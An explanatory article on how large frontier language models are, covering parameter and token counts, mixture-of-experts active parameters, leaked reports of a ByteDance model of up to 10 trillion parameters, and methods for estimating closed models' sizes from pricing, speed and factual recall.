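# How large frontier AI training runs are, how long they take, and what the estimates say about the gap between Chinese and US developers

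## The report of a ten-trillion-parameter model and the terms needed to read it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Doubao, turns text into more text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. A developer starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, using thousands of specialized chips, until the model predicts its training data well. This process is a training run. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

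The largest models now have trillions of parameters. Some developers let anyone download their models, so anyone can count the parameters. Most of the leading US companies publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of computing used to train them, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and Doubao, also keeps most of its models closed. Public information about closed models comes from leaks, industry guesses and outside estimates. Two news stories from August 2026 are typical examples.

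### What LatePost and the Financial Times reported

On August 6, the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing training a model with more than 5 trillion parameters (Chen and Gao, 2026, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*). The reporters described no source for the number, but for the motive they cited several ByteDance employees, who said that teams at Seed, the company's AI research division, had spent the first half of the year reflecting on their position after a language model released in February drew a muted response. Rather than keep chasing rivals at existing sizes, Seed would jump straight to a model several times the size of its peers'. A person close to Seed likened the plan to a gamble. Chen and Gao added that the plan was at an early stage and that ByteDance might never release the model.

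A day later, the Financial Times reported on a larger model that was further along. ByteDance had recently begun training a model that might have "as many as 10tn parameters", according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in the story, the opening of which is carried in OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*. One of them said that the model was in pre-training, the first long stage of a training run, which typically takes three to six months, and that fine-tuning and release would follow if all went well. The exact size would be decided later. ByteDance had not responded when the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx covered both stories that night in *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5* (2026).

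The Financial Times compared the leaked figure of 10 trillion parameters, which describes an unfinished model, with the sizes of three other models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the largest Chinese model released at the time. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation published with the downloadable model. The other two models belong to the US developer Anthropic, which does not publish sizes. A Chinese summary of the story, ifeng Tech's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026), gives industry estimates of about 8 trillion for Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced system at the time, and about 5 trillion for Fable 5. Anthropic has not confirmed either estimate.

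LatePost's figure for the ByteDance model is a minimum and the Financial Times's is a maximum, so a finished model of 7 trillion parameters would be consistent with both. The range is 1.8 to 3.6 times the size of Kimi K3. The Financial Times also wrote that the model could "approach" the size of Mythos. That word is odd if the comparison is between 10 trillion parameters and Mythos's 8 trillion, but it makes sense if the reporters expected the final model to be well below the maximum.

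The stories do differ on what ByteDance was doing. According to Thursday evening's story, it was discussing a model, and according to Friday's story in the Financial Times, it was already pre-training one. The Financial Times may have had better-placed sources, or its sources may have counted preparatory runs as pre-training. The remark that the size would be settled later is also puzzling, because a developer normally fixes the number of parameters before pre-training starts (each one needs a starting value). The explanation could be that developers train smaller trial versions first, or that they can enlarge a model partway through training. Either way, the remark means that 10 trillion was never presented as the size of a finished design.

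Within hours, news coverage had dropped most of these qualifications. The headline of The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* presented the maximum size as the actual size. Zhidx reported the typical length of pre-training as the length of this run, and its headline mistakenly gave 10亿 (one billion) instead of 10万亿 (ten trillion). Nearly two weeks later, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still described a model under discussion, with no official announcement. The closest thing to confirmation came on December 3, when Zhu Wenjia, a senior Seed manager, said in a talk that Seed's next model would be significantly larger. He gave no number, according to Deng and Zhang's *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (2026).

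### Parameters, tokens and operations

A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. For example, a formula might predict the price of an apartment as *a* times the floor area, plus *b* times the number of rooms, plus *c*. Its parameters are *a*, *b* and *c*, and training changes them until the formula fits past sales. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in large rectangular grids, and no single one has a meaning as clear as "price per room".

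Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A tokenizer might cut "unbelievable" into three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". Kimi K3's list has about 160,000 entries. English text comes to roughly 130 tokens per 100 words, so a book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens. Developers also measure training data in tokens. Seed's management puts the pre-training data of the leading overseas laboratories at nearly 200 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). That would fill some 1.5 billion such books, and at least half of it would be text that other models had generated. Deng and Zhang, reporting on the same talk, write that Zhu attributed the number to industry speculation, so it is about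 as reliable as the figures for the sizes of Anthropic's models.

The apartment formula uses every parameter in every prediction. Most very large language models don't, because they are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In Kimi K3, each such layer has 896 experts. A small component called a router scores them for each token and sends the token through 16. Two further experts process every token. Including the parts of the model that all tokens share, Moonshot AI counts 104 billion parameters used for any one token, or 3.7 percent of the total. These are called the active parameters.

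Outsiders can easily get the active count wrong. In July 2026, before Moonshot AI had released the model for download, the DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated it at 50 billion, less than half the true figure. The estimate may have come from multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896, which gives exactly 50 billion. If so, it left out the parameters that every token uses regardless of the router, such as those in the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it.

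The total and active parameter counts can also change independently. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean government-backed model with 256 selectable experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. According to the report, this increased the total to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion. A developer can therefore announce a much larger model without doing much more arithmetic per token. The 5 trillion and 10 trillion figures in the August stories are, by the usual convention, totals, so the active counts can't be inferred from them.

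The unit for counting that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. The apartment formula takes four FLOP per prediction, two multiplications and two additions. In a language model, each active parameter accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing one token with Kimi K3 takes roughly 2 × 104 billion, or 208 billion, FLOP. Training takes more FLOP per token because the training program must also calculate how to change each parameter. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

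The abbreviation FLOP is used in measures of both work and speed, which causes a lot of confusion. Training compute is the total amount of work, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would finish those 208 billion operations in about a fifth of a millisecond at full speed, though in practice it runs slower.

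### Pre-training and post-training

The Financial Times's source said the model was in pre-training, which meant it was still a long way from being a product. During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", a half-trained model might assign "Paris" a probability of 40 percent. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and changes the parameters very slightly, so that the model would now assign "Paris" 41 percent. Repeated across trillions of tokens, these corrections give the model its grammar and facts, and much of its ability to reason. After pre-training, the model can continue text fluently but is not yet a good assistant.

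Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a math problem. If an automatic checker marks three correct, the training program makes the steps in those three more likely. The same method works for other tasks whose outcomes can be scored, such as writing software or operating a computer.

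Both stages shape the final model, and it can be hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed. Zhu said in his December talk that if Seed added a few trillion tokens of distilled data (data taken from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) in post-training, its own model would improve quickly, but its researchers could no longer tell how good their pre-training had been. According to Yicai Global, this was one of the reasons he gave for Seed's decision not to distill. TechNode reported in August that Seed had also set up separate departments for the two stages, with one for pre-training data and two for product post-training (one for business uses and one for chat).

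The "three to six months" in the Financial Times story therefore covers only pre-training. Post-training and testing take additional time, and a developer who dislikes the pre-trained model can stop before starting them.

### Size, training compute and ability

Headline writers tend to conflate a model's size, training compute and ability. Size is the number of parameters. Training compute is the number of operations used to set them. Ability is what the finished model can do, which people mostly measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks). A sentence such as "ByteDance is training a model bigger than Mythos" is about size, but most readers will take it as a statement about ability, and many will assume that ByteDance has the computing capacity to match.

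There is some reason to judge models by parameter count. Chen and Gao wrote that larger models are usually more intelligent, and Zhu argued that small models may do well on everyday tasks but are limited on rare and unusual ones. Zhu also said that training a very large model makes sense only with far more high-quality data. A headline about parameters doesn't show how much compute was used in training, because that also depends on the amount of data. If two models have the same total and active parameters, but one is trained on 10 trillion tokens and the other on 200 trillion, the second uses twenty times the compute.

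Compute also does not fully determine a model's ability. Moonshot AI says that improvements in architecture, data and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning compute into performance. The figure is the developer's own, but if it is roughly right, two runs with the same compute can produce models of quite different ability, depending on who designed them and when.

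Kimi K3 is again the handiest case for comparing size with ability. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The margins vary widely by test. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Kimi K3 was slightly ahead, 93.5 to 92.6. If the industry guess of 5 trillion parameters for Fable 5 is correct, a model a little over half its size came fairly close to it, but the comparison shows very little about size if the guess is wrong.

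Forecasters want both the model's training compute and its ability, because they project future models from the past relation between the two. Investors want to know what ByteDance's spending buys. Deng and Zhang recount a Bloomberg report from May that the company's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion, four times the 2025 level, for 2027. Officials who administer US export controls on advanced chips care most about compute, because a training run of this size would be evidence of how much Chinese companies can still do with the hardware they can get, a point The Next Web also raised.

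The reported figure of ten trillion parameters is not enough to judge ByteDance's model. Readers also need to know what the figure counts, whether its source was in a position to know, and how to check the 8 trillion parameters attributed to Mythos 5, the comparison that makes ten trillion sound so large. To judge whether ByteDance could train the model, they need to know how many parameters would be active, how many tokens it would be trained on, how many chips that would take and for how many months, and whether ByteDance has those chips. They also need to know how ByteDance's computing capacity compares with that of OpenAI or Anthropic, and how many months behind or ahead of the US frontier the company would be if it finished the model.

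## Checking what a parameter count includes and who supplied it

A reader checking a parameter count should first find out who supplied it and whether they could have known it, then what it covers. The count may describe the whole model or only the active part, and a finished model or a planned one. Some developers also leave out components that others include. A reader can check all this in a few minutes for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. For a closed model, the reader often can't find out, and should then use a range in later calculations.

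### Who supplied the number

The most reliable counts come from open-weight models. The developer posts the parameters as files, along with a short configuration file that lists the number of layers, the number of experts and the dimensions of the grids of numbers inside them. Multiplying these gives the count. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reproduces the configuration that Moonshot AI released for Kimi K3. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 have 896 selectable experts each. An expert of this type consists of three grids, which in Kimi K3 measure 3,584 by 3,072. The selectable experts therefore hold

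3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters,

and the attention layers and other shared parts account for the rest of the 2.8 trillion. The check does need some care. Most of Kimi K3 works with grids 7,168 wide, and a reader who used that width for the selectable experts too would get 5.4 trillion.

For the active count, the sixteen experts selected in each of 92 layers come to 49 billion parameters, close to the 50 billion that DeepLearning.AI estimated before the files were out. The two experts that process every token are twice as wide and add 12 billion. Attention and the remaining shared parts add about 43 billion, which brings the total to Moonshot AI's figure of 104 billion. Outsiders already use the file this way. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about how models look up earlier text, takes the arrangement of Kimi K3's layers directly from it.

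The files show a model's size and very little else. The number of training tokens, for example, has to come from the developer's technical report, and readers take that figure on trust.

A statement by the company is the next most reliable source. Alibaba Cloud gives the size of Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model that nobody could download, as "over 1 trillion parameters". Alibaba knows the exact number but had no need to publish it, and "over 1 trillion" could mean 1.05 trillion or 1.9 trillion. Recent company statements about size have held up well. Moonshot AI announced 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the files it posted on July 27 confirm that figure. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in early August with 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters, as Quartz (2026) reported, and released the weights within a week.

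Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, is the best-known source of such statements among leading US developers. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5, xAI's next major model, would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That puts the two older models at about 3 trillion each. In April 2026 he said that the company's Colossus II data center was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5, according to AI Era's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Grok 5 was still unreleased on December 7. In September Musk said that Grok 4.8, an intermediate model about to finish pre-training, had 2.5 trillion parameters, according to ITHome's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). If all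 these figures are right, Grok 4.8 is smaller than Grok 4.

Musk can look up the size of a model that his company has trained, so 2.5 trillion parameters for Grok 4.8 is probably correct. His figures for Grok 5 deserve less weight, because they describe plans and he first gave one of them to investors. SpaceX's securities filing is vaguer, putting the next generation of Grok at "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The wording may be vague because a company can be sued over what it tells investors in a filing.

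The ByteDance figures are less reliable because they come from leaks. An insider can know a model's planned size exactly, but readers of the Financial Times story can't tell whether its three sources had seen the design or only heard about it. LatePost's story somewhat supports the claim that ByteDance was planning a very large model, but it gives little support for 10 trillion parameters because it reported "more than 5 trillion".

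The least reliable parameter counts are estimates with no named source, such as 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. These figures could come from an Anthropic employee, a calculation based on prices and speeds, or one analyst's guess that others repeated, which would deserve very different amounts of trust. DeepLearning.AI's figure for Kimi K3's active parameters was off by half even though the number of experts was already public, and anyone estimating the size of Mythos 5 from outside had much less information.

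### Published and reported sizes

The table lists the main models in this comparison, along with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The figures for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese. Moonshot AI's own report, *Kimi K2* (2025), rounds the Kimi K2 figures to 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters.

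| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | Open weights |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Open weights |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 748 billion, or 552 billion without memory tables | 8 or 16 billion | 1.1% or 2.1% | Open weights |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | Open weights |
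| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Open weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Open weights |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Open weights |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 3 trillion (unconfirmed) | unknown | – | Musk's statement |
| Grok 4.8 | xAI | 2.5 trillion (unconfirmed) | unknown | – | Musk's statement |
| Grok 5 | xAI | 6 or 10 trillion (planned) | unknown | – | Musk's statements |
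| Fable 5 | Anthropic | about 5 trillion (unconfirmed) | unknown | – | Industry estimate |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 8 trillion (unconfirmed) | unknown | – | Industry estimate |
| Unreleased Seed model | ByteDance | more than 5 and up to 10 trillion (unconfirmed) | unknown | – | Leaks |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | not published | not published | – | – |

Only open-weight models have known active parameter counts. Nobody has leaked one for a closed model, although the active count matters most for training compute.

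### From DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro

Total and active parameter counts can grow at different rates, as two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show. V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. V4-Pro therefore has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones.

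DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and an independent guide to the configuration files, *DeepSeek V4* (2026), give enough detail to locate the new parameters, which are in the experts. Both models have 61 layers and a general width of 7,168. The expert parameter counts in the table come from multiplying the published dimensions, as for Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
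|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 58 | 61 |
| Selectable experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Parameters per expert | 44 million | 66 million |
| All selectable experts together | 654 billion | 1.55 trillion |
| Experts used per token in each layer | 8 selected, 1 shared | 6 selected, 1 shared |
| Expert parameters used per token | 23 billion | 28 billion |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
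| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |

DeepSeek made each expert 50% larger and put 50% more experts in each layer, so the total number of parameters in the experts more than doubled. It also cut the number of experts selected for each token from eight to six, which almost offset their larger size. The number of parameters active for each token still grew by 12 billion. Only about 5 billion of that increase is in the experts, and most of the rest is in the attention layers, which DeepSeek redesigned for very long texts.

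According to the independent guide, some early articles said V4-Pro had about 35 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than V3, but DeepSeek's own report gives 49 billion.

### Other reasons why equal counts can differ

Developers do not all count the same components. In September 2026 DeepSeek released a model with a new component, a large table of stored values from which the model looks up a few entries for each token. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion "backbone" parameters and another 196 billion for the table, but its abstract gives only the 552 billion. DeepSeek writes that the model matches V4-Pro's base version with a third of the total parameters, which is correct for the backbone alone. With the table included, the share is 47 percent.

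The same model has two active parameter counts, because it uses 8 billion parameters per token while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing an answer. DeepSeek's summary gives it a quarter of V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, which matches neither count but is close to their average. The Chinese survey includes a general warning with its table that reports define active parameters in different ways.

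Product names can also be misleading about size. DeepSeek uses "Flash" for a price tier. V4-Flash had 284 billion parameters, and its successor, V4.1-Flash, has almost twice as many in the backbone alone.

A planned size can change before release, as the two numbers for Grok 5 show. A count for a planned model is best read as a goal, and a chart that includes it alongside Kimi K3 should label the planned one.

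The largest model that a company trains may also never become a product. A developer can keep it for research, or use its outputs to train a smaller and cheaper model for customers. If ByteDance kept a 10-trillion-parameter model for internal use and its best product was a 2-trillion-parameter model trained with the larger one's outputs, only the smaller model would be a fair match for Kimi K3. Even an open release may differ from the product of the same name. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video, while the download handles only text and shorter inputs. A parameter count taken from the download may therefore not apply to the hosted version.

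File size can also be a misleading guide to parameter count, because a computer can store each parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the files smaller and the values coarser, but the number of parameters stays the same. DeepSeek lists two versions of V4-Pro, both with 1.6 trillion parameters. The base version uses mainly 8 bits per parameter and takes up about 1.6 terabytes. The finished version stores the experts in 4 bits, which cuts the files to about half that size. Moonshot AI also uses 4 bits for Kimi K3's selectable experts, so the model's 2.8 trillion parameters fit in roughly 1.6 terabytes. Kimi K3 therefore takes up about as much space as the base version of V4-Pro, although it has 1.75 times as many parameters.

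### Why US developers stopped publishing sizes

OpenAI used to publish parameter counts, and in 2020 it gave GPT-3's as 175 billion. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of such models. The other leading US developers have mostly done the same, so researchers who experiment on these models now have to describe them from the customer documentation. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives both parameter counts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For GPT-5, it instead lists the kinds of input the model accepts and the lengths of text it can read and write, because OpenAI has not published its size.

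The competitive reason for withholding parameter counts is easy to believe. A rival who knows the total and active counts can work out roughly what a model costs to run and how far the developer could cut prices. The rival can also see which designs are worth copying. The safety reason is harder to assess. Knowing that a model has 5 trillion parameters doesn't help anyone misuse it, though it might encourage competitors to build something larger. Developers may also want to avoid headlines about shrinkage when a new model is smaller than the last one but better, as Grok 4.8 may turn out to be.

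Most of the large Chinese developers release their models for download, which makes the models' sizes public. They also have reasons to advertise size. In its launch announcement, Moonshot AI called Kimi K3 the first open model in the "3T class" and said its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Other companies that want to run the model on their own servers also need the parameter count to plan their hardware. However, the announcement gave only the total count, and Moonshot published the less impressive active count eleven days later with the model files.

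Whether a developer discloses a model's parameter count is more closely tied to whether it releases the weights than to its nationality. OpenAI published exact counts for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and the public knows as little about their size as about the size of Anthropic's. Alibaba kept its top tier closed until Qwen3.8-Max.

This pattern skews any comparison between the two countries. The Chinese figures are mostly exact counts for released models, while the US figures are mostly guesses, so a statement such as "the largest US model is three times the size of the largest Chinese one" relies on a rumored US figure and a measured Chinese one. Kimi K3 is also only the largest Chinese model whose parameters outsiders can count, and ByteDance or another company may already be using a larger one. When the Financial Times compared its leaked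 figure of 10 trillion parameters with those for Kimi K3 and Mythos 5, only Kimi K3's count, the smallest of the three, could be verified.

### What a total count is good for

Total parameter counts still matter despite these warnings, because they set two limits that no design removes.

The parameter count limits how much a model can store. A parameter held in 4 bits cannot contain more than 4 bits of information, so a model with more parameters has room for more facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for mixture-of-experts models, which is that the amount of computation depends on the active parameter count and stored knowledge depends on the total.

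DeepSeek's own tests fit the rule fairly well. It trained V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) on nearly the same amount of data, 32 and 33 trillion tokens. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the base models scored 30.1 and 55.2 respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they scored 90.8 and 92.6. Extra thinking time did not close the knowledge gap. At their highest reasoning setting, the finished models scored 34.1 and 57.9 on the factual questions, compared with 94.8 and 95.2 on a hard mathematics competition.

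V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so this comparison alone can't show that the total made the difference. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers limited separate evidence that the total matters, from only two small mixture-of-experts models and one kind of test. The researchers trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal values and predict whether a statement is true, on models of many sizes. They could compare the two mixture-of-experts models with related ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token. In both cases, the probe's error matched that of an ordinary model whose size was closer to the mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count than to its active count. One of the mixture-of-experts models had 34.7 billion total parameters and only 3 billion active ones.

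A model can store much less knowledge than its capacity allows, though. DeepSeek's older V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 28.3 on those factual questions, slightly below V4-Flash, which has fewer than half as many parameters. DeepSeek also reports that V4.1-Flash, trained on 45 trillion tokens, has about as much world knowledge as the base version of V4-Pro despite being less than half its size. A ten-trillion-parameter model from ByteDance could store far more knowledge than Kimi K3, but how much it did store would depend on its training data.

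The other limit is memory. A token may need any of the experts, so the company running a model normally keeps all of them loaded in its chips, including the idle ones. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.6 terabytes would fill 20 of them. Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more chips, partly because the experts have to exchange data quickly. Ten trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take up 5 terabytes, enough to need 63 H100s before storing any of a user's conversation.

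## Estimating the size of a closed model from outside

Anyone who pays for access to a closed model can see its price, how fast it generates text and how well it answers factual questions. All three depend partly on the number of parameters, so researchers have tried to use them to estimate that number. They can test a method on open-weight models, whose parameter counts can be checked from the files, and the errors there show roughly how far to trust the method on a model like Fable 5.

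### Price and speed

The chips running a model have to read its active parameters from memory to generate each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes, and the chips can together read 10 terabytes per second. They can then generate at most 100 tokens per second for a single user. With 200 billion active parameters, the limit would be 50 tokens per second, and since the chips cost the same per hour, each token would cost twice as much.

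Providers usually process requests from many users together, though, so that one pass through memory produces a token for everyone in the batch. A bigger batch lowers the cost per token but usually slows the output for each user. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates this trade-off from the speed at which chips calculate, read memory and exchange data, and searches for the best batch size and way to split a model between chips. A provider can serve the same model faster at a higher price, so an outsider has to look at price and speed together.

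In late 2024, Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for the AI research group Epoch AI, that the leading models had shrunk to roughly a tenth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most 55 tokens per second, and GPT-4o generated 100 to 150. Erdil compared these figures with what scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would cost to run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Assuming GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely repeated figure that OpenAI did not publish, he estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15 per million output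 tokens.

Erdil gave several reasons for the shrinkage. Demand after ChatGPT's launch had made running models a much larger expense, so it was cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more data. The 2022 Chinchilla study had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Distillation made small models more capable, and models that reason at length before answering need to generate text quickly, which favors smaller models.

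He did not expect the trend to last, and gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Sizes did grow again. According to Musk, Grok 3, released in February 2025, had about 3 trillion parameters. The size of the largest well-known open-weight model rose from 405 billion parameters, for Meta's Llama 3.1, to 2.8 trillion, for Kimi K3. Nobody can score the forecast properly, because most of the models it covers are closed. The 200 billion figure for GPT-4o is unverified for the same reason.

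The error may be larger than a factor of two. If a company charges $10 per million tokens, its own cost could be $5 or $2, and that difference alone changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.5. Chips read a parameter stored in 4 bits twice as fast as one stored in 8, so a 4-bit model can look half its actual size. Newer chips can also make a model look smaller. An outsider usually doesn't know the margin, the precision, the hardware or the batch size.

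Price and speed are also better evidence of a model's active parameters than of its total. The difference shrinks with a large batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model. An outsider who knew that a closed model had 100 billion active parameters would still have to guess what share of the total that was. With DeepSeek V3's share of 5.5 percent, the total would be 1.8 trillion, and with V4-Pro's 3.1 percent it would be 3.2 trillion. Erdil's scaled-down versions of GPT-4 presumably kept GPT-4's active share. If OpenAI gave GPT-4o a smaller share, its total could be well above 200 billion.

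In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti estimated model size from price alone. They took a public database of about 276 models in April 2026 and compared size with the price of input tokens for the models whose size was known. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. It rose from 0.38 for models from 2024 to 0.80 for those from 2026. They then fitted a curve for each year and used it to estimate the size of closed models.

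The estimates are not believable. Claude Opus 4.6 comes out at 46 trillion parameters and GPT-5.2 Pro at about 145,000 trillion, a figure that Premoli and colleagues call likely inaccurate. GPT-5.2, at $1.75 per million input tokens, comes out at 74 trillion, while GPT-5.4, at $2.50, comes out at 11 trillion. The cheaper model gets the larger estimate because it appeared in December 2025 and is therefore placed on the 2025 curve. Doubling the price quadruples the estimated size on the 2026 curve and multiplies it by about eight on the 2025 curve, so any extra profit margin adds trillions of parameters to the estimate. Closed models probably carry larger margins than the models of known size, many of which any company can download and offer at close to cost.

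Some estimators use price as one clue among many. The AI commentator Alan D. Thompson (2026) combines it with benchmark scores, the developer's supply of chips, news reports and private information from laboratories. He had put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters each before Musk gave that figure in November 2025. This is a good result, but it counts as only one success because xAI had already said that Grok 4 was further training of an existing model. Outsiders also can't tell how much the private information contributed. Thompson cites Erdil's 200 billion as independent support for his own estimate of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, but that support is weak because Erdil's figure was for a different model, GPT-4o.

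### Factual recall

A model that knows enough obscure facts must have at least a certain number of parameters, because it has to store those facts. Unlike the product of 17 and 24, the founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) can't be calculated, so a model must have memorized it. Storing one year out of a plausible 500 takes about 9 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. Memorization stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters hold at most 450 gigabytes.

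In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the AI company Pine AI turned this argument into a way of estimating a model's size. Li assembled 1,400 factual questions. The language model GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, most of which turned out to be easy. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one example of their work. Li wrote or collected the other 97 by hand.

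The questions were then sorted into seven tiers of 200, based on the smallest of six existing models that could answer each one. The first tier contains questions that a model with half a billion parameters can answer, such as the capital of Norway. The second contains questions that this model gets wrong but one with 7.6 billion parameters gets right. The seventh contains questions that none of the six could answer, such as which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into.

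Li tested open-weight models on the questions and fitted a straight line through their scores. In the current version of the paper the line is

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions),

so a model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. For a closed model, Li measures the score and solves for the size. A score of 70 percent gives about 760 billion parameters and a score of 75 percent gives about 1.6 trillion. Five points, or roughly 70 questions, are enough to double the estimate.

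### From 9.7 trillion to 4.7 trillion

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2026. Its table, which Thompson reproduces, gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly on social media.

Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and got zero for a refusal. The paper stated that a model's average on a tier could fall below zero, but the code set negative averages to zero.

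Small models tend to guess at hard questions and get them wrong, so their average on a hard tier might be −0.6, which the floor raised to 0. Large models had few negative averages, so the floor narrowed the score gap between small and large models and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a much larger lead in size.

The researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 percent, as ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. After they removed the floor and these questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They used this result to show that a defensible change in scoring could move the estimate by a factor of six, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the true size.

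Removing the floor was not clearly an improvement. The scoring rule is arbitrary either way, and the version with the floor fits the open-weight models better. Its R², the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for, was 0.917, compared with 0.815 after the corrections. But a better fit to models of known size is not enough to choose between the rules, because rules that fit these models about equally well can give very different estimates for larger ones.

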